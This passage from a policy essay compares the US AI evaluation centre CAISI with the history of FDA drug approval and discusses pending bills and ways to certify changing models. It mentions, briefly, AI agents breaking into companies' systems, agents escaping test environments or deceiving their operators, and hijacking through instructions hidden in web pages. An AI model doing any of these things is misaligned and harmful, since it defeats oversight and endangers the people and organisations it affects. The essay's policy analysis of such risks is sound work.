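The centre has a poor reputation for procedure, partly because the rules for testing the most capable models are secret. It stopped releasing its findings and did not publicly explain why. Two former officials also told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. However, the centre still invites public comments on its draft guidance.

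The centre's moral reputation depends mostly on whether people think it is independent. Critics of the new reporting arrangement fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Nobody has produced evidence of an altered finding. But the centre is also industry's main contact and opposes some regulation abroad, so it will find it hard to convince sceptics that it puts the public first. The FDA faces the same suspicion over user fees, but it can at least point to the drugs it has turned down.

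AI companies and other evaluators take CAISI seriously, members of Congress from both parties want to keep it, and most of the public has probably never heard of it.

### Compared with the FDA of 1906 and 1938

The table compares the three-year-old centre with the FDA's earlier forms, because it would be unfair to compare it only with an agency that has had its veto since 1938.

| | Bureau of Chemistry after 1906 | FDA after 1938 | CAISI in 2026 |
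|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Act of Congress | Act of Congress | The administration, with yearly funding from Congress |
| Access before sale | None | Maker of a new drug must apply | By agreement with the company |
| Power to stop sales | Only against adulterated or mislabelled goods already on sale | Can refuse a new drug that may be unsafe | None |
| Who tests | Government chemists | The maker, with FDA review | CAISI and outside partners |

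CAISI sees some products before their release, which Harvey Wiley's chemists could not demand in 1906, but its legal position is otherwise weaker than theirs. They could take a company to court over a false label, while CAISI can't punish a company that misdescribes its model. The administration seems to trust AI companies to correct their own faults, as Wiley trusted medicine makers, but he had a law to use against medicine makers that didn't.

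The American Medical Association's council of 1905 is a closer match. It had no legal force either, but it could penalize companies through the association's control of advertising. CAISI might gain a similar power through government purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support the evaluation of AI before federal agencies acquire it. If companies could lose federal contracts over a poor result, they would have to care about the test even without a licensing law. So far, CAISI only helps with evaluation under the agreement.

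The gap with the FDA of 1938 is wider, and the veto explains only part of it. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, told the public how weak the agency's powers were. It's hard to imagine CAISI's acting director doing that. The former officials who described the centre's new reporting arrangement wouldn't give their names because they feared trouble for colleagues still working there.

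When AI agents broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026, CAISI could have explained what went wrong and what powers it lacked, but the White House led the response, with a secret framework and a voluntary accord. The incidents may still lead to legislation, but CAISI would not get the credit the FDA got in 1938.

CAISI does have an early form of conceptual power. If companies and other governments adopt its way of measuring uplift, CAISI will have influenced what counts as evidence of danger. Unlike the FDA's standards of evidence, CAISI's guidance is voluntary, so it will spread only if people find it useful or expect a future law to require it.

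### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release, for example to a hundred million people. The AI Now Institute is also interested in drug regulation's review before release, because an agency has the most influence over a company that is still waiting to sell its product.

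This argument is particularly strong for open-weight models. Inspectors could track down bottles of elixir in 1937, but nobody can recover every copy of a model that people have downloaded, so a check after release may be too late to prevent harm.

The Cato Institute, which also criticises the FDA's power over drugs, argues that licensing AI would slow useful products and protect large companies that can afford to comply. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has also rejected an "FDA for AI". Trump gave the administration's reason in the June order, saying that "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle American innovation.

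The drug lag after 1962 is good evidence for this side. A drug review of standard length would be too slow for leading AI companies, which now release new models several times a year. Even Carpenter warned, in a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell, that approval regulation would fit frontier models badly if governments simply copied it.

The point about large companies is less convincing as a defence of present policy. The White House has shown its testing framework only to a select group of companies. A small developer can't prepare for a threshold it isn't allowed to see, while the companies that have seen it can help choose who gets early access to the strongest models. A published licensing rule could also favour large companies, but smaller competitors could at least read it and challenge it in court.

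### Congress after the midterms

Most politicians who want a stronger CAISI are not proposing an agency like the FDA. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

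Legal status would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but the bill wouldn't give it a veto. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a larger package, *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026). Roll Call reports that it would give the centre legal status, add safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws.

A Senate bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would write the centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, co-sponsored it. On 7 October she went further and proposed a six-point framework, which Roll Call described in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under the framework, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as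 AI agents escaping their test environments. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, independent auditors would check that companies met the standards, and companies would have to report serious failures.

An aide said that government experts might test for help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell has not settled how the government would enforce the standards, though the aide mentioned civil and criminal penalties. Her plan calls for closer review of models with dangerous abilities but doesn't clearly require companies to get permission before release, so it falls somewhere between CAISI's voluntary tests and the FDA's veto.

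Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which could make Cantwell chair of the commerce committee. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by then will have to start again. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

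## Who would gain from an AI approval and defend the body that gave it

Most of the AI bills before Congress would still let companies sell a model without the government's approval. A good result from a government test would therefore have to offer companies something other than permission to sell. Customers might pay more for a tested model, or the test might protect companies from something they fear more than testing.

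### What customers can judge for themselves

Like the industries that fought federal approval, AI developers mostly sell freely already, and large ones could comply more cheaply than small ones. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, expected large developers to cope best with heavy reporting requirements, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff who documented how they assessed catastrophic risks. But large drug companies had the same advantage in 1962, and it didn't lead them to support approval.

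Buyers can judge some things about a model but not others. A firm can spend an afternoon trying two models on its own invoices or computer code to see which does better, but no patient can compare heart drugs this way. A government verdict on everyday usefulness would add little to what the firm can learn from its own test.

Customers are much worse at spotting rare failures. Suppose an AI agent deletes a database once in every 50,000 tasks. A firm that tries it on 500 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. An ordinary trial also won't show whether an attacker could take over the agent by hiding instructions in a web page. A tester that buyers trusted could give them information about these risks that would be worth paying for.

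### Harm to people who aren't customers

Catastrophic risks are different because most of the victims would not be customers. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers incidents in which a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the model must also have helped someone make a weapon, committed what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

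Customers have less reason to pay for safety improvements when most of the harm prevented would have fallen on other people. Suppose testing a model and fixing its faults would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That is worth $5 million a year to society. If the model has 100,000 business customers and all the harm would fall on them, each should be willing to pay $50 a year for the improvement. If only 1% of the harm would fall on them, each should be willing to pay 50 cents.

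Some customers might even pay to avoid the improvement. A person who wants help with a weapon prefers a model that doesn't refuse, and refusals may also annoy a chemist with a legitimate question. In the economists' model of confidence, testing raises demand because buyers learn how well a product will work for them. They don't learn that from a test of what the product might do to strangers, so such a test doesn't raise demand in this way.

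Drugs have much less of this problem. Thalidomide injured babies, but the mothers who had chosen to take it cared about the harm as much as any buyer could. In all eight of the earlier industries, the harm fell mainly on buyers or users, so those cases can't show how companies behave when it falls on outsiders. Nuclear power may be a better guide. Few people check a reactor's licence when they choose their electricity, and the government requires one because the neighbours can't protect themselves by buying electricity elsewhere.

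A developer may still want an approval to reassure outsiders, who vote and can demand regulation. But the approval would then serve as political protection, which is most valuable just after an accident and less valuable once people stop worrying.

### Signs of demand in 2025 and 2026

Some developers publicize government testing of their models. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them. OpenAI evidently found the help useful, but the announcement doesn't show whether customers would pay more for a model because CAISI had tested it.

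Governments are among the customers asking for AI to be checked. In April 2026, California's governor signed an order setting up a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm warns that standards written for one purpose can soon shape what the wider market expects.

In late 2025 several American insurers, including W.R. Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, instead began to offer cover for AI agents alongside audits against its own standard. If insurers came to trust a government tester, a good result could make insurance cheaper for a developer's customers. So far, the start-up offers a private alternative to a government verdict.

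The "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models under Trump's June order also stand to gain. A bank could use such a model to find security holes in its own systems before criminals had a model as good, and Ropes & Gray expects the choice of partners to matter for competition. These firms might defend the scheme, but they value it for the early access, which would be just as useful if the government's tests were poor.

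The developers' public support for legislation is more recent. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Trahan's office, collected praise from evaluation researchers, think tanks and safety groups, but quoted no AI developer. The quotes were a sponsor's selection, and a developer missing from them didn't necessarily oppose the bill. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed the parts of the bill that would require independent audits. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

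This happened during a political panic. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly voiced fears about the companies' products. OpenAI may have wanted audits for their own sake, or it may have expected something stricter if it kept quiet.

### Audits in exchange for a block on state laws

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given developers a more definite benefit than trust by blocking state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they handled catastrophic risks (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Independent auditors would have had full access to the companies' records,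 staff and systems, and companies that failed to comply could have been fined up to $1 million a day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

CAISI would have gained a great deal from this exchange. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft would have moved the centre out of NIST, let it write rules for the auditors and given it $100 million a year, ten times its maximum budget for 2026. He also found that a company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to do anything about the faults the auditor found.

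The draft would mainly override the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, though Trahan's office acknowledged that it would also override a California law on disclosing training data. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the block a "generational mistake", and ARI paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan for AI safety so far, but he opposed passing it as written because he thought courts would probably read the block too broadly. He would have accepted a one-for-one replacement of the state safety laws with federal ones.

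The FRONTIER Act came close to that. It would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but would leave alone state laws that protect children or regulate how people use AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), the sponsors argue that one national standard is better than fifty different state standards.

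Relief from the existing state laws may not be worth much. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft's safety sections borrowed heavily from those laws, and only the Illinois law required third-party audits. A company that already complied with all three would have saved some paperwork, but gained more from protection against laws that states had not yet passed. The sponsors narrowed the block in July, which left developers with less to gain, yet OpenAI still endorsed the audits two months later.

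The exchange is also limited as a source of support for an evaluator, because a block on state laws helps every developer, including those whose auditors are unhappy and those too small to need an auditor. FDA approval rewards the company whose drug passes. The block gives companies a reason to defend the statute, but no reason to want a good verdict or to care whether the evaluators are competent.

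Companies might also get relief from state AI laws without accepting audits. In January 2026 a coalition asked Congress to temporarily block certain state AI laws while it worked out a lasting national framework (Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026)). Obernolte himself had supported a 2025 proposal that would have suspended many state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. If developers think such a bill can pass, they have little reason to accept auditors in return for the same relief.

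The June draft would have helped CAISI find defenders by having the audit rules and the block both expire after three years. Companies that wanted to keep the block would have had to ask Congress to renew both. Drug companies likewise ask Congress to renew user fees, but they want the reviewers those fees pay for, while AI companies might have been happy to lose the auditors.

### Protection from lawsuits

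Protection from lawsuits could make companies want the approval itself, because they would get that protection only by passing the evaluation. An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let developers certified by private bodies use the certificate as a defence in some injury cases. Congress set a precedent in 1957, when it limited how much the owners of licensed nuclear reactors could owe after an accident.

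The FRONTIER Act, as summarized by Rep. Trahan's office, contains no such shield and preserves generally applicable laws, which would normally include negligence law. Victims could still sue a developer that had passed its audits, as a patient sued Wyeth over an approved drug.

Testing might still help in court. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join the government's voluntary reviews, courts and customers could come to regard taking part as reasonable care, and a company that stayed out would look careless. But testing can also hurt a company that releases a model after a tester finds a dangerous flaw, because the victims' lawyers will want the report. Ropes & Gray warns that courts could order companies to hand over information about security flaws that the companies share with the government.

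Lawsuits partly make up for the lack of customer demand for protecting outsiders, because they let outsiders make a developer pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. They work poorly for the largest disasters, when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Still, shielding developers that pass the test from lawsuits would weaken one of their few commercial reasons to avoid harming outsiders. If developers only had to pass the test, it would have to be very good.

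### Who could do what doctors did

Doctors gave the FDA's decisions much of their force because they chose drugs for other people, couldn't run large trials themselves, and could lose their licences or be sued if they chose badly. Insurers reinforced this by refusing to pay for unlisted products. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell judged that comparable institutions for AI were still at an early stage.

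The nearest equivalent to a prescribing doctor is probably the security officer of a large company, who decides which AI tools employees may use and which data the tools may see. Such officers can't test every model, so a clear government finding on how easily an attacker could hijack one would save them work. But their duty is to their employer, so they have no particular reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger make a pathogen. A chief executive who wants the newest model can also overrule them. And anyone can open an account with an AI company without going through a security officer, whereas patients need a prescriber to get a prescription drug.

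Liability insurers have a better reason to care about outsiders, since they pay when a customer injures somebody else. But they lack a record of losses from AI. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with hurricanes and tornadoes, which whole industries exist to model, and doubt that anyone can yet assign useful probabilities to some AI risks. Insurers may find it easier to exclude such risks than to price them. Policies also have limits, so other people would bear most of the cost of a very large disaster.

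Auditors would know more about the models than security officers or insurers, but they would sell the verdict rather than rely on it. Under the Illinois law, the developer pays its auditor, and Bullock predicts that auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Europe's notified bodies had a similar incentive when certifying stents. The FRONTIER Act is meant to counter this incentive by having the Commerce Department license the auditors of the largest developers and having Congress's watchdog report each year on their independence.

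Licensed auditors would have a strong reason to defend the office that licensed them, because without the law they would lose most of their customers. Fathom, whose head wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, praised the FRONTIER Act within a week of its introduction. But auditors might oppose the office if it began doing the tests itself.

Like the pharmacologists who sat on the FDA's panels in the 1960s, evaluation researchers can tell good methods from bad and explain the difference to Congress. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for clearer auditing provisions and for state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. But researchers don't choose which models other people use, so a company that ignores them loses no sales. Many also need a developer's cooperation to study its models closely.

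### Would large developers defend a strong body?

A few very large developers could be powerful defenders of the approval body. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply only to companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A group this small can organise easily, and each member has enough at stake to lobby even if the others do nothing. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, partly because a regulator can keep track of them.

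These companies also have reason to fear unexpected restrictions from a government without a proper evaluator. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock describes this as a de facto licensing regime, imposed suddenly and without due process. AI developers might accept regular testing to avoid such surprises, as shrimp canners accepted FDA inspectors to avoid seizures.

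The FRONTIER Act offers them such a bargain. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. If the company demanded a hearing, the government would quickly have to hold one and justify the order, and the company could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight might value that predictability more than relief from three state laws. The act would also give the government a stronger power over models than CAISI has ever had.

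One reason not to expect much from the developers is what they have supported so far. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier law, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal rules, according to a letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025). But that law requires little of them. Bullock notes that xAI complies with it by publishing a bare-bones account of its safety practices. In September 2026, OpenAI was the company most in favour of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who have their own bill for a federal testing programme, wrote that month that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

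Anthropic's position complicates this argument because the company objected that the talks might produce too little regulation. It may have been sincere, or it may have wanted rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors could. Parke-Davis's motives for supporting strict vaccine rules in 1902 are similarly uncertain, though those rules improved vaccines regardless of its motives.

The developers' support has achieved little so far. Several AI chief executives called for regulation in September, and Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee between the start of the summer and 17 September, but none had reached the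 House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

For a developer, defending CAISI against the administration would be riskier than lobbying for a bill. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, also imposed the export controls on Fable. A developer that objected to the centre's staff reporting to the White House would be criticising an administration that had already taken one company's model off the market. Drug companies kept quiet about the FDA's layoffs in 2025 for much the same reason, even though they had decades of experience with the agency and a legal right to a decision on their drugs.

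People who don't buy AI models have to make their demands through politics. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI (2026)). These groups would probably defend a strict evaluator more readily than developers would, because they don't need its permission. But they also told the Senate not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. That makes it hard to recruit both these groups and developers, since a bill that broadly blocked state laws might win over more developers but would turn many of the groups against it.

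## What would be approved when a model has many uses and keeps changing

Developers, auditors and consumer groups can't defend an approval until somebody decides what it covers. This is simple for most drugs because the FDA approves one compound, at stated doses, for stated uses. But people use a single AI model for computer code, tax questions and chemistry homework, and it may behave differently next month.

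### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that allow the FDA's system to work. The agency can identify each product and the company responsible for it. It has tests that measure the main risks. It can see when a company is developing and testing a drug, and it can punish anyone who sells one without permission.

Some of these conditions come from outside the FDA. Hospitals and research funders know about many trials, and patients want medicines their insurers will cover, so a secret drug would find few buyers. Drug companies also make more money from new products than old ones, which gives even a rich company a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. AI developers replace their products even faster, so they would have at least as much reason to please a regulator that could refuse the next one.

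AI meets the other conditions unevenly. The leading developers are well known, and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could probably detect it. Modifying an existing model is much harder to detect. Officials also see little of what goes on inside the companies. By comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, but some of the harms an AI model could do may not have occurred to anyone yet.

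Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risks. But they tell readers not to treat their analysis as "an impossibility result". The missing conditions could develop, as they did for drugs over most of a century. They recommend studying how well approval regulation fits AI.

Enforcement depends on defining the product, because officials can't punish a company for selling an unapproved model unless they can say which changes turn an approved model into a new one.

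### Where a model begins and ends

Pharmacists dispense the same compound that patients took in the trials. Doctors may prescribe it for conditions that aren't on the label, but the listed uses still define which patients and benefits reviewers consider.

A general-purpose model has no such list of uses. An official deciding whether its benefits outweigh its risks would have to compare the hours it saves programmers with the chance that it helps a poisoner. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug differed more than twentyfold between pancreatic and prostate cancer. A single decision on a general-purpose model would have to apply one standard to uses that differ far more than those two cancers do.

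The model also changes after approval. Its developer updates it, and customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. A model that can browse the web and run programs can do things that the same model can't do in a chat window. If a developer releases three versions a year and customers can switch each of four tools on or off, there are 48 configurations a year before any fine-tuning.

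This also makes it harder to learn from accidents. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they took the same compound. Suppose a fault harms one AI user in 10,000. Among 100,000 users of a single product, officials would expect about ten cases. If those users were spread evenly over 48 configurations, there would be about one case for every five configurations, and officials might not realise that the cases had the same cause.

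Openly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest case. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator could know everything about the original model and never see a version that someone modified at home. Even with a closed model, a company that builds a legal-advice service on it may add its own safeguards while knowing little about how the developer trained it. Officials who approved only the developer's model would miss those safeguards, but if they approved only the finished service, they would be asking the company to vouch for a component it can't inspect.

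A veto on sales can also come too late. A drug shelved after failing its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a model could do harm before its developer applies to sell it, if thieves steal it or the developer uses it internally. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main difficulties for approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need permission for some earlier steps, such as a large training run. The FDA's power to stop a drug's first human trial, years before anyone applies to sell the drug, is a precedent.

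### One drug review, two new models

A standard FDA review takes about a year, counting the 60-day check that the application is complete. Anthropic had Fable 5 available by 12 June 2026 and released Fable 5.2 in November, about five months later. If Fable 5 had entered a standard drug review on 12 June, the decision would have been due in June 2027. At one new version every five months, a second successor would have appeared in April 2027, before the decision.

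The table applies the same interval to other periods.

| Period | Length | Successors released |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 0 |
| Priority drug review, with the 60-day check | 8 months | 1 |
| Standard drug review, with the 60-day check | 12 months | 2 |
| Human trials of a drug | 6 to 7 years | 14 to 16 |

These figures are rough because they come from one interval and leave out Anthropic's other models. Counting every model and update would make the mismatch worse.

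The burden of a review depends mainly on its length relative to how long the product will sell. A standard drug review takes about a year, a fifth as long as the five years of protection from copies that a new drug usually gets. A thirty-day model review would be a fifth as long as the five months between the two Fable models. By that measure it would be about as burdensome as the drug review, if testers could learn enough in that time.

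According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 Act gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug, and the 1962 amendments extended this to 180. But companies had to do most of the testing before that period began, and testing remains the most expensive part of getting a drug approved. AI testers can run many attacks on a model at once and don't have to wait to see whether patients fall ill, but some harms, such as the effects of relying on a chatbot for company, may still take months to show up.

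A waiting period for every update could also make models less safe. If someone found a way to hijack an AI agent, its users would need a fix within hours. In a letter to the FDA about medical AI, the technology trade group CTA warned that rules built for physical devices could undermine rapid safety updates.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA can already review some changes to medical software in advance. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe those changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effect they could have.

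Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of skin lesions and wants to retrain it on photographs from newer phones. In its plan, the company would describe that change, explain how it would choose the photographs, and set the accuracy the retrained version must reach. The company could then release any retrained version that reached that accuracy. A change that wasn't in the plan, such as diagnosing a different disease, could need a new review.

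Companies had the first of these plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). As with drug efficacy before 1962, the FDA's staff found a practical answer before they had clear legal authority for it.

Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use some form of AI, but none that use generative AI. In August the agency asked for advice in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change its policy.

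The FDA usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative devices, the paper warns that the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is considering tests loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first answer questions that test its clinical knowledge and safety. It might then run alongside real care without affecting it, so clinicians could compare its answers with what they did.

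The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. But the model's developer may update it without asking the device maker. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several ways the agency is considering handling such changes. A company might only have to keep internal records of some changes, but might need the FDA's permission before making others.

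Device makers may not know enough about the underlying model to judge an update to it. The FDA has therefore suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files, which device makers could refer to in their applications. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that this resembles an arrangement for drugs in which a gel capsule maker can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. Submitting a file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

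Some devices could also get worse without anyone deliberately changing them. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under the FDA's current quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release. The agency is also considering regular retesting, and asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, has found the FDA reluctant to do this in practice.

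The FDA's experience with drugs gives it a reason to hesitate about relying on studies done after approval. A company has less incentive to finish them quickly once its product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

### What doctors and companies asked for

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health-care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA, which in 1962 wanted doctors to judge drugs for themselves, now asks for risk-based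 oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to tests of general "competency". It wants the FDA to evaluate how well a device performs particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, under a defined intended use. It also warned that if a small difference in classification leads to much heavier duties, companies will design products to stay just inside the lighter category.

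The Chamber has an interest in narrower tests, but a defined use does make the FDA's job easier. For the skin-lesion software, reviewers know who will use it, what a wrong answer could do to a patient, and what doctors would do without it. They can give the old and new versions the same test and see which is more accurate. An update to a general-purpose model might improve its chemistry in a way that helps a student and a bomb-maker equally, so a higher score wouldn't show whether the update benefited the public.

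The same rule leaves a large gap, because a product may fall outside the FDA's authority if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, said most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". General chatbots are outside that space, although one study found that nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. Leaving general-purpose models alone helps keep the FDA's task manageable, but an AI evaluation body would have to judge them.

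### Approving the developer's procedures

If models keep changing, officials could approve the company instead of each version. They would check how a developer tests its models, guards them against theft and responds to accidents, and a developer that passed could release new versions without seeking approval for each one. The FDA does this on a small scale with a change control plan, approving the company's method before the new version exists. The vaccine law of 1902 also relied heavily on licensing and inspecting factories.

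In 2017 the FDA began a pilot with nine companies to see whether it could certify software developers and then review their medical products more lightly. When the pilot ended in 2022, the agency concluded that it would need new legal powers to run such a scheme properly.

This approach would cause little delay and could cover models that a company uses only internally. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, particularly when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Inspectors could also end up checking only whether the company had completed its paperwork.

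A seal on a developer's procedures would be convenient for the developer because it would remain valid after every update. It would be less informative for buyers, since a bank choosing between two of the developer's models would find the same seal on both. One serious accident could make people doubt everything else the developer sold. The regulator might then hesitate to withdraw the seal, as Carpenter's model predicts for drug approvals, and the decision would be even harder if hospitals and banks already depended on the developer's models.

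### Approving each stage of development

*Certified Safe* describes a scheme that borrows from how American regulators certify aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. It would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would grow, and show that the agreed security measures were in place.

While the model was training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. Once the model was finished, the developer would run those experiments. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating where and how the developer could deploy it.

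Checking a model in stages would address theft and internal use better than a single check before sale, and could shorten the wait at the end. But the approach depends on the computing threshold catching the right models, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it may not. A developer can add abilities to a finished model through fine-tuning or tools, which use far less computing power than the original training. The rules would have to specify which of these changes send a model back to an earlier stage.

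A seal from this process would give a buyer the most information, because it would concern one model under stated conditions, but it would also go out of date soonest. Suppose a seal adds $10 million a month to a product's sales. It would add $600 million to a drug company's sales over five years of protection, but only $50 million to an AI developer's if customers moved to a successor after five months. If each successor needed the whole process again, many developers would want the seal only because the law required it, though permission to sell would still be valuable, as it is for drugs.

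### Review after a jump in ability

A regulator could instead approve a model once and let it change until tests showed it had become much more capable. The developer could fix faults and make small improvements freely. The regulator would spend its time on the few updates that might create a new danger.

The rule would need careful wording. Suppose it required a review whenever an update raised a model's score on a hacking test by more than five points. A developer could raise the score by 20 points without a review by releasing five updates that each added four. Officials could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they had reviewed. As another safeguard, *Certified Safe* suggests estimating a model's abilities at several points during training to see how predictably they grow.

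Risk can also rise without a gain in ability. An update might make a model less likely to refuse a request for help with a weapon, or a customer might give it access to a company's bank account. The trigger would have to cover weaker safeguards and new tools as well as higher scores. Using scores would give developers a reason to prefer tests their models do badly on, so the government would need to control the tests.

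This kind of seal could last through many small updates, which would make it worth more to a developer than one that expired every five months. Customers would have to trust that somebody was measuring the updates, and they would need to know whether their own version was still covered. With open weights, a buyer could use a digital fingerprint of the tested file to confirm that a copy was unaltered, but the seal could not cover a fine-tuned version.

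The FDA's batch certificates for penicillin are a partial precedent for checking every new version of a model. The certificates worked because each batch was supposed to match the last, whereas developers want each new model to be different. But developers do try to keep some things constant, such as a model's refusal to help with weapons and its resistance to hijacking. A tester could check those on every release and publish a dated result for that version. A buyer would learn less from the result than the word "approved" seems to imply, but a security officer could use it when deciding whether to install an update.

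## Whether an AI evaluator's verdicts could be trusted and checked

A security officer should rely on a dated test result only if the test was sound. Over time, the officer also needs a way to see whether the tester is usually right. In their model of confidence, Carpenter and colleagues assume that test results are visible, unbiased and impossible for the company to predict, but each of these conditions is hard to meet when testing AI models.

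### Tests the public doesn't see

A developer can test a model in private as often as it likes. Suppose a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing a test on any one run. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, the chance that the public sees a pass rises to 67%.

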